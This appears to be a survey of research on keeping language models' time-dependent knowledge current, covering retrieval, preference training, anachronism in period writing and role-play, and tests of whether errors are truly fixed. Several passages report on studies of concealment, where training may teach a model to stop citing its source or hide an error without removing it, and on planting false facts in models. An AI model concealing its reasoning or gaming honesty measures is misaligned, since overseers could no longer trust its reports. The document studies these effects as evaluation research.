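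Preference pairs made by correcting a model's own answers, as in *EVER* by Kang and colleagues, also suit training with retrieval. Even without training, *EVER*'s corrections raised the share of correct claims in biographies written by Llama 2 7B from 79% with ordinary retrieval to 86%. If the prompt for both answers includes the evidence, training on the pair doesn't reward the model for stating facts it has no source for.

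### Learning when to search

WebGPT learned to search by imitating people. Newer methods let the model learn by trial and error. In *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the prompt states that the model can search any number of times. When the model writes a query between two special markers, the software runs the search, adds the results to the text and lets the model continue. The reward depends only on whether the final answer exactly matches the reference, so the model isn't directly rewarded for writing a good query.

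Reinforcement learning normally adjusts the probability of every token in an attempt. When the model retrieves documents, many of those tokens come from the retrieved pages, and the model should not learn to reproduce them. Jin and colleagues therefore left the retrieved text out of the calculation, which made training more stable. Across seven question sets, the method's average relative gain over ordinary retrieval baselines was 41% for Qwen2.5 7B and 20% for the 3B version. *ReSearch* (2025) describes a similar method, which also trains the model without examples of reasoning to imitate.

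Rewarding a model for its final answer encourages it to search only when searching makes the answer more likely to be right. In an invented example, a model attempts a question eight times, searching in four attempts and answering from memory in the other four. If all eight answers are right, they earn the same reward and training favours neither approach. If only the searches lead to the right answer, training favours searching. Training mostly on questions the model can already answer from memory therefore does little to encourage searching, even for facts that later change.

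One solution is to train on questions whose answers changed after the model's cutoff. *LiveSearchBench* (2025) offers a way to produce them automatically by comparing two snapshots of Wikidata and keeping questions that concern new or updated facts and have exactly one answer. Ordinary question sets are less suitable because, as *How often do Answers Change?* (2026) points out, most treat answers as fixed.

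The training set should also include questions that don't mention a change. *BlindToChange* (2026) distinguishes between finding changes when asked and looking for them when needed. A user who asks who runs a company gives no hint that the chief executive resigned last week, so the model has to recognise that this kind of fact can change.

### Balancing memory and documents

In *DynaQuest*, Lin, Li and Ng (2025) trained a model to answer questions about facts that change. They built 22,586 test questions from two months of changes to Wikipedia's infoboxes, the panels of key facts beside many articles. They found the changes by comparing versions of the infoboxes about two weeks apart. In the first half of September 2024, for instance, France's prime minister changed from Gabriel Attal to Michel Barnier.

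Their training method, CARL, uses reinforcement learning on older questions with altered documents. In some cases, the researchers replaced the right answer with an unrelated name or with one that was right in a different period. In others, they swapped two names from different periods. In all these cases, the model had to give the answer the altered document supported. The researchers also removed every sentence containing the answer from some documents, and the model then had to answer from memory.

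A right answer earns 5 points and a partly right one 4. The reward for a wrong answer depends on the documents:

| | Wrong answer appears in the documents | Wrong answer does not appear there |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer is in the documents | +2.5 | −2.5 |
| Right answer is not in the documents | −2.5 | 0 |

If the documents contain both an outdated name and the current one, answering with the outdated name still gets half marks. "I don't know" gets the same reward as a wrong guess from memory, so training gives the model no reason to abstain.

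These are the percentages of exactly right answers for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over the four test periods:

| Documents in the prompt | Untrained | Fine-tuning on right answers | CARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Five passages | 39.0% | 39.9% | 40.7% |
| Five full pages | 50.9% | 53.0% | 54.5% |

Retrieval accounts for most of the improvement. Replacing passages with full pages added about 12 points, while CARL added fewer than 4. A developer whose model can read long prompts should therefore try full pages before training it. CARL's gain is small but fairly consistent, and removing any one of the four kinds of training case lowered the score by 1 to 2.3 points.

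In the fourth kind of case, where the documents lack the answer, CARL rewards a right answer from memory, while Trust-Align rewards a refusal. A developer has to decide which behaviour suits the product, since training on both without an instruction to distinguish them would teach the model opposite responses to the same prompt.

### When following a document means repeating its errors

A model that has learned to follow its documents will also follow outdated ones. Suppose two prompts ask, "Who was prime minister of France on October 1, 2024?" The right answer is Barnier, who replaced Attal on September 5. In the first prompt, the model would answer Barnier without documents, but the only document is a page from August that names Attal. In the second, the model would answer Attal without documents because its training text ended before the change, and the document is a page from late September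 that names Barnier. The table shows what each habit would probably produce, predicted from what the training rewards rather than measured.

| Habit | Correct memory, stale page | Outdated memory, current page |
|---|---|---|
| Relying on memory | Barnier | Attal (wrong) |
| Following the document (Context-DPO) | Attal (wrong) | Barnier |
| Refusing when documents are insufficient (Trust-Align) | A refusal at best, otherwise Attal with a citation (wrong) | Barnier with a citation |
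| Searching when it improves the answer (Search-R1) | Barnier if the model searches again and finds a newer page, otherwise uncertain | Probably Barnier, unless the model relies on memory |
| Balancing memory and documents (CARL) | Probably Attal (wrong) | Barnier |

A page from August can't establish who held office in October, so under Trust-Align's rule the model should refuse to answer. But Trust-Align's training gives the model little practice at rejecting a page that contains a plausible answer with the wrong date. CARL has a similar weakness, because three of its four kinds of training case reward the model for taking the name from the document.

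Nearly every trained habit succeeds on the second prompt, so a test that uses only recent changes and current pages will make following documents look better than it is. The harm from following documents depends on how often they contradict a correct memory or a newer source that the search missed. It will probably be lower in a well-kept company collection than on the open web.

To train a model to judge documents instead, a developer can vary the dates and sources while keeping the subject the same:

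| Date in the question | Documents | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | August page naming Attal, September page naming Barnier | Barnier, citing the September page | Attal, citing the August page |
| June 2024 | The same two pages | Attal, citing the August page | Barnier, citing the September page |
| October 2024 | August page only | A new search or, without a search tool, "Attal as of August" and a warning that this may have changed | Attal, with no date or warning |
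| October 2024 | Government page from September naming Barnier, later anonymous post naming someone else | Barnier, citing the government page | The name in the post |

The June question prevents the model from succeeding by always choosing the newest page. The anonymous post does the same for questions about the present, where false stories are often newer than reliable reports. The order of the pages should also vary, so that the model can't succeed by always choosing the first or last page.

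The pages used in training should be genuine where possible. *Context-DPO* and CARL use altered documents so that the model can't answer from memory, but this also rewards it for accepting false statements. Genuine pages about facts that changed after the training cutoff avoid this problem, and the model still can't answer from memory. *DynaQuest* found thousands of such changes in two months, and Ouyang and colleagues keep each superseded answer and mark it as outdated, so both datasets could supply material for training pairs.

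Training only on recent changes would still teach the model that documents are always better than memory. The developer should therefore add changes from before the cutoff, pairing an old page with a question about a later date. If the model reliably gives the right name without documents, the chosen response can state it and point out that the page is too old. If it doesn't, the chosen response should be another search, because rewarding the right name would encourage the model to guess. Whoever labels the pairs needs to see every passage with its date, which GopherCite's raters could not. None of the training experiments above used this combination of pairs, so how well it works is unknown.

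## Anachronism in writing and role-play set in the past

Writing set in the past is harder for a model than answering a factual question about the past, because the model has to leave out what people learned later. When asked who held an office in 2019, a model can use everything it has learned to find the one right answer. But if a user asks for an encyclopedia entry on beriberi as it might have appeared in 1913, an entry that correctly blames a poor diet could be an anachronism, because many writers then blamed a fungus.

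Text set in the past also has to match the wording and outlook of its period. An 1888 medical textbook explains blood flow with the sentence "The real cause of the flow is the ventricular stroke." A modern model wrote instead that the heart's contraction and relaxation are the "primary driver". Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, point out that all of the model's words existed in 1888, but "primary driver" is rare before 1960. The textbook's wording also implies a single cause, while "primary driver" does not.

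Neither retrieval nor preference training is well suited to writing and role-play set in the past. Retrieval adds text to the prompt without removing anything from the weights, so the model still has its knowledge and habits from later periods. Preference training can make modern phrasing less likely, but someone has to judge which of two answers better fits a setting such as 1888, and nobody alive has direct experience of that period.

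### Imitating the prose of a period

In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) first tried the easiest method, showing a model some period prose. They gave GPT-4o passages from books first published between 1905 and 1914, stated the date, and asked it to continue in the same style. People are poor at dating short passages, so the researchers trained a small model to estimate publication dates and compared its estimates for the continuations and for real passages. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions of estimates, which is 0 when they are identical and rises as they differ more.

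| Source of the text | Divergence from real passages |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one example in the prompt | 0.310 |
| GPT-4o, twenty examples in the prompt | 0.350 |
| GPT-1914, trained only on books from 1880 to 1914 | 0.006 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned on period prose | 0.002 |

Prompting failed to produce text that matched prose from the period, and twenty examples worked no better than one. The estimated dates for GPT-4o's text peaked in the twenty-first century. Fine-tuning on about 2,000 passages and their real continuations brought the estimates very close to those for genuine prose from the period. The fine-tuning was supervised and used no rejected answers, so the result is not evidence about preference training.

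The date judge probably relies on coarse features of style, and a passage can sound right for its period while containing later ideas. The researchers therefore picked 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently. One, from 1913, describes sunrise on the moon in rich colours, because nobody had yet seen photographs of a world without an atmosphere. The researchers wrote a question for each passage, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the questions and passages, and tested it on held-out questions.

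Three experts first judged whether single answers were plausible for 1914. They accepted 48% of the answers from the ordinary GPT-4o-mini, 64% from GPT-4o and 80% from the fine-tuned model. But they found the task difficult, often had to look things up, and agreed only moderately with one another. They also did not judge any real passages, so it is unclear how many of those they would have rejected.

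In a second test, other experts saw four unlabelled answers to each question and tried to pick the one from a period source. They chose the real passage 56% of the time, the fine-tuned model's answer 30%, GPT-4o's 10% and GPT-4o-mini's 4%. When they chose either the real passage or the fine-tuned model's answer, they chose the real passage 65% of the time, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell the two apart. The fine-tuning cost $29.50, which makes it a reasonable choice for someone who only wants to avoid jarring prose.

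The prompted models also included disclaimers that no writer in 1914 could have written, such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that". These appeared in up to 20% of their answers, depending on the model.

### Scoring answers when many would be right

*Chronologic*, a larger test, builds on the finding that experts compare passages better than they rate single ones. It has 866 questions based on 187 English texts from 1831 to 1930, and it avoids famous authors whose work models might have memorised. Some questions ask the model to fill in a missing clause or sentence, and others to write a short passage or a line of dialogue. Another group tests what people knew at the time. One of these asks for the main advantage of the ferrite rod antenna from the viewpoint of a 1924 radio handbook. The right response is "insufficient information", because such antennas did not exist until the 1940s.

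For 520 of the simpler questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 compares the model's answer with the real one, without being told which is which. The model's answer passes if it is judged at least as good. The other 346 questions allow partial credit. Each has several reference answers, some real and some wrong but tempting, and Claude Sonnet 5 picks the better answer from every possible pair. A Bradley–Terry model then uses these choices to give each answer a strength. As with the reward scores in RLHF, the chance that one answer is picked over another depends only on the difference between their strengths.

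One question is how a US Army engineer in 1861 would have judged whether rifled guns would replace large smooth-bore ones. Two real answers had strengths of 4.33 and 1.40, and the best imitation, by Claude Opus 5, had 1.34. GPT-4o's answer had a strength of −1.65, which gives the weaker real answer about a 95% chance of beating it. GPT-4o wrote that both types would coexist "until rifled technology matures further", which assumes an outcome that was still in doubt in 1861. A final step converts strengths to a 0–100 scale, on which the average real answer scores 90.

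Two further models judge style. One estimates how well the prose fits its date, and the other how much it resembles human writing rather than a language model's. These are some of the results:

| Model | Missing text | Writing | Knowledge | Fit to date | Resemblance to human prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 19.6 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 65.8 | 11.9 |
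| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 38.9 | 53.8 | 62.7 | 98.9 | 88.4 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 92.3 | 28.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 99.3 | 23.7 |

Writing scores have nearly tripled since GPT-4o, but the best model still scores 18 points below the average real answer. The remaining errors are often caricature. Newer models put "thee" and "thou" into nineteenth-century dialogue where they don't belong, and make female characters too pious.

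The fine-tuning of GPT-4.1 was also supervised and used 340 examples. It brought the prose close to the right date, but the model's scores fell by 27 points on missing text and 6 on knowledge. Its writing score rose by about 10 points, just short of the 11 that Underwood and colleagues consider statistically significant.

How the prompt describes the context also matters. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the wrong date and author for each question, its writing score fell from 68 to 54. A prompt that asks for "an Indian historian in the 1920s" is therefore likely to work better than one that asks only for a voice from the past.

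The automatic ranking is about as reliable as a human one, but neither is very reliable. On 90 pairs of model answers, many deliberately chosen to be close, six human judges agreed with the ranking 69% of the time and with one another 67% of the time.

### Recognising an anachronism and avoiding it

Models can often distinguish their own weak imitations from the real text. Underwood and colleagues took answers that had scored below half marks and had the model that wrote each one choose between it and the real passage. The reasoning models chose the real passage 71% to 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They may partly have been detecting machine prose rather than a poor fit with the period, since even the newest models scored under 30 for resemblance to human writing.

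Factual anachronisms are easier to spot. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, asked GPT-4.1 whether US presidents could have done certain things in office, such as flying in an airplane. They report accuracy of 95% to 99.8%. Their table also contains lower figures, down to 90.8%, but these are identical to another test's results and may be a copying error. The model's mistakes included saying that Barack Obama could have used generative AI as president and that Zachary Taylor could not have been photographed in office.

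GPT-4.1 did worse when it had to compare several lifetimes. When given four presidents who had all been alive at the same time, it recognised the overlap in only 62% to 66% of cases. Style and outlook are even harder to check this way, because attitudes don't have a birth date or year of invention.

A model that can date an event may still fail to ignore it when told to. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) told models to answer as if their knowledge ended in a particular year. One test used 900 events from the thirteenth century onwards that Llama 3.3 70B could date correctly. The researchers set the pretend cutoff between zero and nine years before each event and asked whether the event had ever occurred. The model correctly answered "No" only 72% of the time.

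The success rate rose to 89.5% when the model first briefly restated its cutoff and then recalled relevant facts with their dates. However, the correct answer was always "No", so a model that gave only that answer would have scored 100%. The test doesn't show whether the model still answers correctly about events from before the cutoff.

Later knowledge is harder to exclude when it affects an answer indirectly. On multiple-choice questions about the consequences of events after the cutoff, GPT-4o chose correctly 51% of the time with the plain instruction, 66% with the two recall steps, and 25% when told to think step by step. Asai and colleagues suggest that open-ended reasoning brings up the facts the model should ignore. However, step-by-step prompting made almost no difference to gpt-oss-120b, and the models that write best in *Chronologic* are reasoning models. Reasoning may help when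 a model uses it to check a draft, but hurt when it only gathers related facts.

The recall steps helped less with word meanings. GPT-4o gave a word's older meaning 67% of the time with the plain instruction and 71% with both steps. A developer who uses these steps for fiction should keep them out of the visible text, since a character living in the past would not mention a knowledge cutoff.

### Role-play at one point in a story

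Role-play is a clearer test of retrieval because the events in a novel have a fixed order. *TIMECHARA* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024) contains 10,895 interview questions for 14 characters from four series of novels, including Harry Potter and The Lord of the Rings. Each question places the character at a particular moment in the story. For example, if Harry is asked in his first year at school who his wife is, he shouldn't know that he will marry Ginny Weasley.

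The researchers tested several methods on 600 of the questions, with GPT-4 Turbo judging the answers against notes on what each character knew. These are the percentages of consistent answers when GPT-4 Turbo also played the characters:

| Method | Questions about the character's future | Questions about past facts |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 46.5 | 59.0 |
| Retrieval from the novels | 33.5 | 72.0 |
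| Retrieval limited to earlier events | 50.0 | 72.0 |
| Narrative experts | 92.5 | 67.5 |
| Narrative experts and limited retrieval | 93.0 | 74.5 |

Ordinary retrieval improved answers about the past but made the character reveal the future more often, because the search returned later scenes. Limiting the search to earlier events prevented this. Even so, the score was only 3.5 points higher than with no retrieval, which was within the margin of error. The model had already learned the later books in training, and filtering the documents couldn't remove that knowledge.

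The "narrative experts" are extra calls to the same model. The first identifies the book and chapter a question refers to and determines whether that scene lies in the character's future. If it does, the software adds an instruction not to answer or mention later facts. Another call checks whether the character was present at a past scene. The method works by using the model's knowledge of the future to decide what to withhold, so its results depend on the model. With GPT-3.5, the score on future questions rose only from 29% to 47.5%.

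The gain also applies to a fairly easy kind of anachronism, because each question points to a particular event or fact that the model can check before replying. This check would miss a modern phrase or attitude that appears in an answer about something else.

Two newer benchmarks help diagnose such failures. *Staying In Character* (2026) has 2,442 questions that a character could answer and 1,944 that the character should refuse, so a model can't score well by refusing everything. *CHARM* (2026) separates failing to recognise the limits of a character's knowledge from recognising them and answering anyway. In the first case, the developer could supply a timeline or add a step like the narrative experts. In the second, the model already has the information it needs, so training is more promising.

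### Retrieving sources from the period

Retrieval is more useful for supplying what people knew and thought at the time. Mahadeshwar, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Source Diversity for RAG in Historical Research*, asked three Qwen3 models ten questions with and without historical documents about Napoleon in English, French and Dutch. Standard similarity measures suggested that the documents hardly changed the meaning of the answers, but an analysis of how the answers framed people and events found large shifts in perspective. The perspective was much the same "flattened" one across languages without documents, and became more varied with them, in ways that depended on the language.

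Restricting retrieval to period sources helps if the user wants period viewpoints, but the choice of archive then influences the answer. *Chronologic* includes a question about how much Western education in India owed to the British politician Thomas Babington Macaulay. A colonial government report of 1882 gave Macaulay's advocacy the decisive role, while the Indian nationalist historian Baman Das Basu, writing in 1922, credited Indians themselves. A filter that kept everything published before 1923 would include both, so the model would also need information about whose view the user wanted.

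A search can also return too many sources from one part of a period. HistoRAG, a retrieval system for historians, divides the period into time windows so that each part is represented (Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann, 2026). Filtering by publication date suits writing and role-play set in the past better than it suits ordinary factual questions, because it excludes later histories, which would bring in later knowledge and judgements.

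### Models trained only on old text

The most thorough approach is to train a model from scratch on only old text. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 54 billion tokens of English dated 1700 to 1913. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens from before 1931. Similar models exist in other languages, such as those in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which were trained on Polish texts written before 1918.

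Underwood and colleagues (2025) called training only on text from the period the one method guaranteed to avoid anachronism. In practice, the guarantee depends on the documents being dated correctly. Asked who was US president in 1936, Talkie named Franklin Roosevelt and listed New Deal laws. It had also picked up some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Modern introductions and footnotes in old books can cause such leaks, and so can wrong dates in library records. Luo and colleagues traced information in TypewriterLM about the 1964 Civil Rights Act to a series that the library had dated by its first volume.

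Such leaks seem to be rare. Luo and colleagues asked the models about 1,744 historical events and counted how often they gave correct information beyond what was in the question. Talkie did so for 53% of events before its cutoff and 0.9% of those after it. One version of TypewriterLM scored 20% and 0.6%. Its 0.6% is less reassuring than Talkie's 0.9% because TypewriterLM recalls little even about its own period. The test also can't detect later social values, which may leak in without any datable fact.

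A training cutoff does not help a model distinguish between periods before the cutoff. Talkie's training data includes text from the 1920s, so a story set in 1850 still requires it to leave out 70 years of later knowledge. In *Chronologic*, prose from the chat version of Talkie seemed about 13 years too modern on average, while GPT-6 Astra's was off by 4 years.

Models trained on historical text are considerably less capable than modern ones. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, TypewriterLM scored 36% and Talkie 50%, while Qwen3 4B, a much smaller modern model, scored 66%, where guessing would give 25%. Some of this gap reflects the test's modern language. When Luo and colleagues removed modern topics and rewrote the remaining scenes in older prose, Talkie scored 52% and Qwen 54%.

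Poor scans are another cause. Levine and colleagues estimate that a model learns 30% as efficiently from ordinary machine transcriptions as from human ones, and 70% as efficiently when the machine transcriptions have had simple cleaning. Newer transcription models make fewer errors but sometimes insert modern facts.

Whether Talkie is better than a modern model depends on the use. Its base version had the best overall score when *Chronologic* measured how much probability each model assigned to the real answers compared with wrong ones. A historian needs this ability to estimate how likely a statement was in 1910. But when the models wrote their own answers, Talkie's chat version scored 33 for writing and GPT-5.6 scored 72.

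A model that has only learned to continue old books needs further training to hold a conversation, and the ready-made material for that training is modern. Levine and colleagues first fine-tuned Talkie on questions and answers made from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and other old reference works. They then used DPO on pairs of the model's own answers, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. Talkie's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5, but an earlier, smaller version wrote in listicles after this stage. Preference training introduced this anachronism, apparently because the judge model favored modern habits.

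Luo and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning instead of preference training. Their training answers contained only words from a passage written before 1914, plus a short list of function words. This keeps out later vocabulary, but old words can still express new ideas. Claude Opus also wrote the questions for the smaller of the two training sets. The restriction did limited harm, as the better version of TypewriterLM won 46.5% of comparisons with GPT-1900, a smaller historical model fine-tuned on answers that a modern model had written freely.

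### Preference pairs from period prose

Since models recognise weak imitations better than they avoid writing them, their judgements could in principle supply preference pairs. The simplest kind of pair doesn't need a judge, because the chosen answer is a real passage and the rejected one is the model's imitation. But the two differ in every way that human prose differs from machine prose, so training might teach the model to sound human without making it sound right for the period. The chosen passage may also contain facts the model has never learned, and training on these can encourage confabulation.

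Alternatively, the model could write two answers and choose the better one itself. Both answers would be within its abilities, but the labels would be less reliable. The 71% to 84% success rate comes from comparing weak answers with real passages, and with two imitations the model would have no human prose to recognise. A developer can test this without any training by having the model write several answers and pick one. If its picks score no better than random ones, training on pairs it chose the same way is unlikely to help.

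Direct trials of preference training in this area have mostly concerned voice and character, and a convincing voice is not evidence that a model withholds facts from after its period. *ERABAL* (2024) used supervised fine-tuning and then DPO to keep role-playing models in character. *The Foundry* (Bergman, 2026) used ORPO to reproduce James Madison's voice, drawing on 468,000 words of primary sources. *Inkling Gutenberg DPO LoRA* is a DPO add-on for period prose, which its developer, nbeerbower, describes as a matter of style, not factual knowledge.

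*ACTOR* (2026) comes closer to a usable design. Each of its preference pairs contrasts what a character did in the source text with something the character would not have done, and the two are matched for length and format. Because DPO alone may not make the correct behaviour more likely, the method adds a loss on that behaviour, much as *PretrainRL* did for facts.

For period writing, matching could go further by using real passages on both sides. *Chronologic* contains two genuine descriptions of clothes that would work as a mirrored pair:

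| Request | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A fashion note for an American magazine in the 1870s | A blue piqué dress with linen braid | A yellow pelisse in gros de Naples, a silk |
| A fashion note for a British magazine around 1830 | The yellow pelisse | The blue piqué dress |

Both passages are human prose, so the model can't succeed by avoiding machine-like writing. It also can't succeed by always choosing the more archaic wording, which should discourage misplaced "thees" and "thous". The pairs would still need to vary the author's viewpoint within a single year, because a model could learn which fabrics belong to which period while giving every Victorian the same opinions.

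## Testing from the outside whether a failure is gone

Asking a model the same questions under different conditions often shows whether a fix has removed the cause of an error, compensated for it or concealed it. Most of these tests need only prompts, so they also work on models whose weights are not public.

### Removed, compensated for or concealed

Suppose a model used to name a club's former coach and now names the present one.

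| Outcome | What has happened | What a tester would observe |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | The model no longer favours the former coach | The right name survives new wordings, forced answers and light retraining, with no documents or date supplied |
| Compensated for | The model still favours the former coach, but a document or a date in the prompt brings out the right name | The former coach returns when the tester takes the document or date away |
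| Concealed | The model still favours the former coach, but training keeps that name out of its answers under some conditions | The former coach stays away with nothing supplied, but returns under other conditions |

Fixing an outdated answer means removing the model's preference for it when the question is about a later date. The model should keep the old fact and still answer that Tom Brady played for the Patriots when the question is about 2019.

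Removal is also the hardest outcome to establish. If the old error comes back in one test, that is good evidence that the fix did not remove it for that fact, but even if the model passes every test, the error might still appear in one that nobody ran. The same fix can also have different outcomes for different facts.

Retrieval is designed to compensate for a model's errors rather than remove them, so a wrong answer with search off doesn't count against it. *Position* (2026), which objects to loose use of the word "unlearning", describes a similar dependence in systems that route certain prompts around a model's usual behaviour. The original behaviour can reappear if the router fails or someone removes it. A test of a retrieval system should check whether it detects a failed search and declines to answer or warns the user, or whether it answers from memory without a warning.

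### Taking the documents away or spoiling them

The simplest test is to ask every question again with search off. If retrieval was the only remedy, the error rate should return to roughly what it was before. If it doesn't, something else in the system has changed. If the developer also trained the model, the result shows how much of the improvement depends on retrieved documents.

The next step is to leave search on but replace the retrieved passages with irrelevant or outdated ones. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tests several of these conditions on a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B. In all but the closed-book condition, the prompt included an instruction to answer only from the passages.

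| Passages in the prompt | Right | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search results | 77.6% | 12.2% |
| None | 83.7% | 0% |
| True but irrelevant passages | 0% | 100% |

The model identified irrelevant passages every time, but it also failed to give answers it could have given from memory. It sometimes did this even with ordinary search results. The model correctly named the San Francisco 49ers as Colin Kaepernick's team without documents, but answered "Not enough information" with them. The study used only 37 different questions, mostly about famous subjects, so the six-point advantage of answering without documents is unlikely to hold elsewhere.

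False passages were harder for the model to handle. Fasolino altered names, numbers or statements in up to three passages per question. Among the questions the model had answered correctly with clean passages, it failed on 36% when one passage was false and 72% when all three were. Many of these failures were abstentions, but an abstention didn't always mean the model had rejected the false text. Of the answers that repeated a false value, 58% also declined to commit to an answer, so a tester who searched only for refusal phrases would have missed the false values in them.

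Testers should also record which passages they actually changed. When Fasolino's software tried to alter numbers in all three passages, it succeeded only 6% of the time because most passages had no suitable number.

A page on the right subject that lacks the answer is a stricter test than an irrelevant page. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) gives the example of a system asked how much a company raised in December 2018. The retrieved text covered 2018 but not fundraising, and the system answered that the company had raised nothing. *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph* (2026) uses the term "negative rejection" for declining to answer when neither the documents nor the model's own knowledge is enough.

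To test how a system handles outdated documents, the tester can replace a page with an earlier version of it. The tester should count separately the answers that give the page's date and those that present the old fact as current.

### Changing the wording, format and language

If training taught a model to respond to a particular form of question, the old error may return when the form changes. But models are inconsistent across wordings without such training too, so the tester needs to measure that inconsistency as a baseline.

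Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, reworded factual and mathematical questions and tested 13 models on them with random sampling switched off. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 percentage points, but for up to 23% of questions, the most common result across the rewordings differed from the result for the original wording.

Some of these changes were between wrong answers and abstentions. GPT-3.5's result changed on 21.8% of the SimpleQA questions, but it answered only 9.1% correctly with the original wording and 6.8% by majority over the rewordings. Changes to or from a correct answer could therefore account for at most 15.9% of the questions.

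A developer should therefore reword the questions for both the original and the repaired model. If the repaired model gives the former coach's name under some wordings, that is evidence of concealment only if its answers vary more with wording on the corrected facts than on facts it answered correctly before the repair.

A test's format can matter as much as its wording. In *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) trained models on multiple-choice questions in 12 languages and then tested their free-form answers. For Qwen 2.5 7B, a method called DCO, which makes a model's answers agree across languages, raised multiple-choice accuracy by 5 to 6 points but changed free-form accuracy by less than one point. A reinforcement learning method raised multiple-choice accuracy by 3 to 5 points and free-form accuracy by 8 to 9. For OLMo 2 7B, the improvement from DCO did carry over to free-form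 answers. The free-form test also used different facts, so format may not be the only reason for the gap.

A correction made in one language may not carry over to another. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) describes a model whose training data covered certain subjects only in English. Its score for transferring facts about them to Persian was 39.9%, and most of the facts remained inaccessible. If a developer corrects a coach's name in English and the old name still appears in Persian, the correction may have worked, but only in English.

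### Asking for consequences and pushing back

A model can learn a new answer to one question without changing its answers to related questions. After correcting a model's answer about which team Tom Brady played for in 2020, a tester could ask in which state he played his home games that year. "Florida" fits the corrected answer, and "Massachusetts" fits the old one.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a test of this kind. They changed single facts in models and asked about the consequences, which they called ripple effects. In one example, they gave the musician Prince an invented brother, Nicholas Carminowe, and applied six criteria:

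| Criterion | What should be true after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Prince is also Carminowe's brother |
| Composition with the new answer | A question about the professions of Prince's siblings now includes Carminowe's |
| Composition with another subject | Carminowe is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince |
| Other names | Carminowe is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson |
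| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sister |
| Specificity | Prince's mother is unchanged |

The evaluation included only edits that had worked on the direct question, and only test questions that the model could answer beforehand. Three methods that edit the weights had an average accuracy between 38% and 66%, depending on the model and the set of facts. Putting the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that" worked better, by an average of 29 points over the weight-editing method ROME on LLaMA 7B. A model can therefore handle a fact's consequences better when the fact is in the prompt than when it is written into the weights. When either approach failed, the model usually abstained or gave a new wrong answer, and it kept its original answer in no more than 32% of the failures.

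Newer models also suffer side effects. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, trained false facts, such as Lyon being the capital of France, into four Qwen and Gemma models. They then asked about facts linked to the changed ones through shared people, places or things. Across about 139,000 comparisons, roughly 36% of previously correct answers became wrong after the change. The models were more likely to get a fact wrong if its answer had many links. Training in true facts may do less damage, but a developer should still retest related facts that the model used to get right.

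Another test is to challenge the model's answer. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.3 70B false facts, for example that cakes usually bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. With a persuasive system prompt, the model used the false fact in practical tasks like writing code for an oven, but often abandoned it when told to reason from first principles or when a second model argued against it. After fine-tuning on thousands of invented documents that assumed the fact was true, the model usually kept it, except where it contradicted basic science or history.

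A true fact supplied by retrieval may be similarly fragile if the model's memory contradicts it. If a user insists that the former coach still has the job, the model could return to its old answer. The test should also include correct objections, since a model that never changes its answer would pass a test made up only of mistaken ones.

### Questions unlike the training data

If a developer trains a model on changes of sports coach from 2015 to 2020, the test should include other kinds of job, changes from before and after those years, and kinds of question that the training left out. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3 8B wrote better biographies after training but became far worse at handling false premises. By contrast, Gu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model without using biographies, and it became nearly as accurate on them as a 70-billion-parameter model that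 had not had that training.

A question that mentions a change is too easy a test of whether a model still makes a temporal error. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) describes 689 questions that don't name particular dates or events but whose answers depend on whether the model uses knowledge from after a chosen year. A tester can check a correction the same way, for example by asking the model, without drawing attention to the date, to draft an invitation to a club's head coach and seeing which name it uses.

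A test loses much of its value once developers train a model to pass it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) reports that when Qwen3 8B went along with a false fact from its prompt, it almost always named the prompt as the source. Sutradhar and Roger trained the model to use such facts as if they were its own knowledge, then used reinforcement learning to penalise any mention of the prompt. This raised the scores on their main measure, including on kinds of question not used in training. But they warn that the higher scores are harder to trust, because the model may have learned to stop mentioning the source without treating the fact any differently. For the same reason, a developer who rewards "I don't know" in training can't rely on counting that phrase to show that the model has become more honest.

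### Retraining on some facts to see whether others return

A more demanding test needs access to the weights or to a fine-tuning service. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, applied it to unlearning, which tries to make a model forget chosen information. They trained Llama 3 8B to forget facts that can't be worked out from one another, such as the years of major twentieth-century events. They then retrained the model on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. The retraining had not taught the remaining facts, so any that came back must still have been in the weights.

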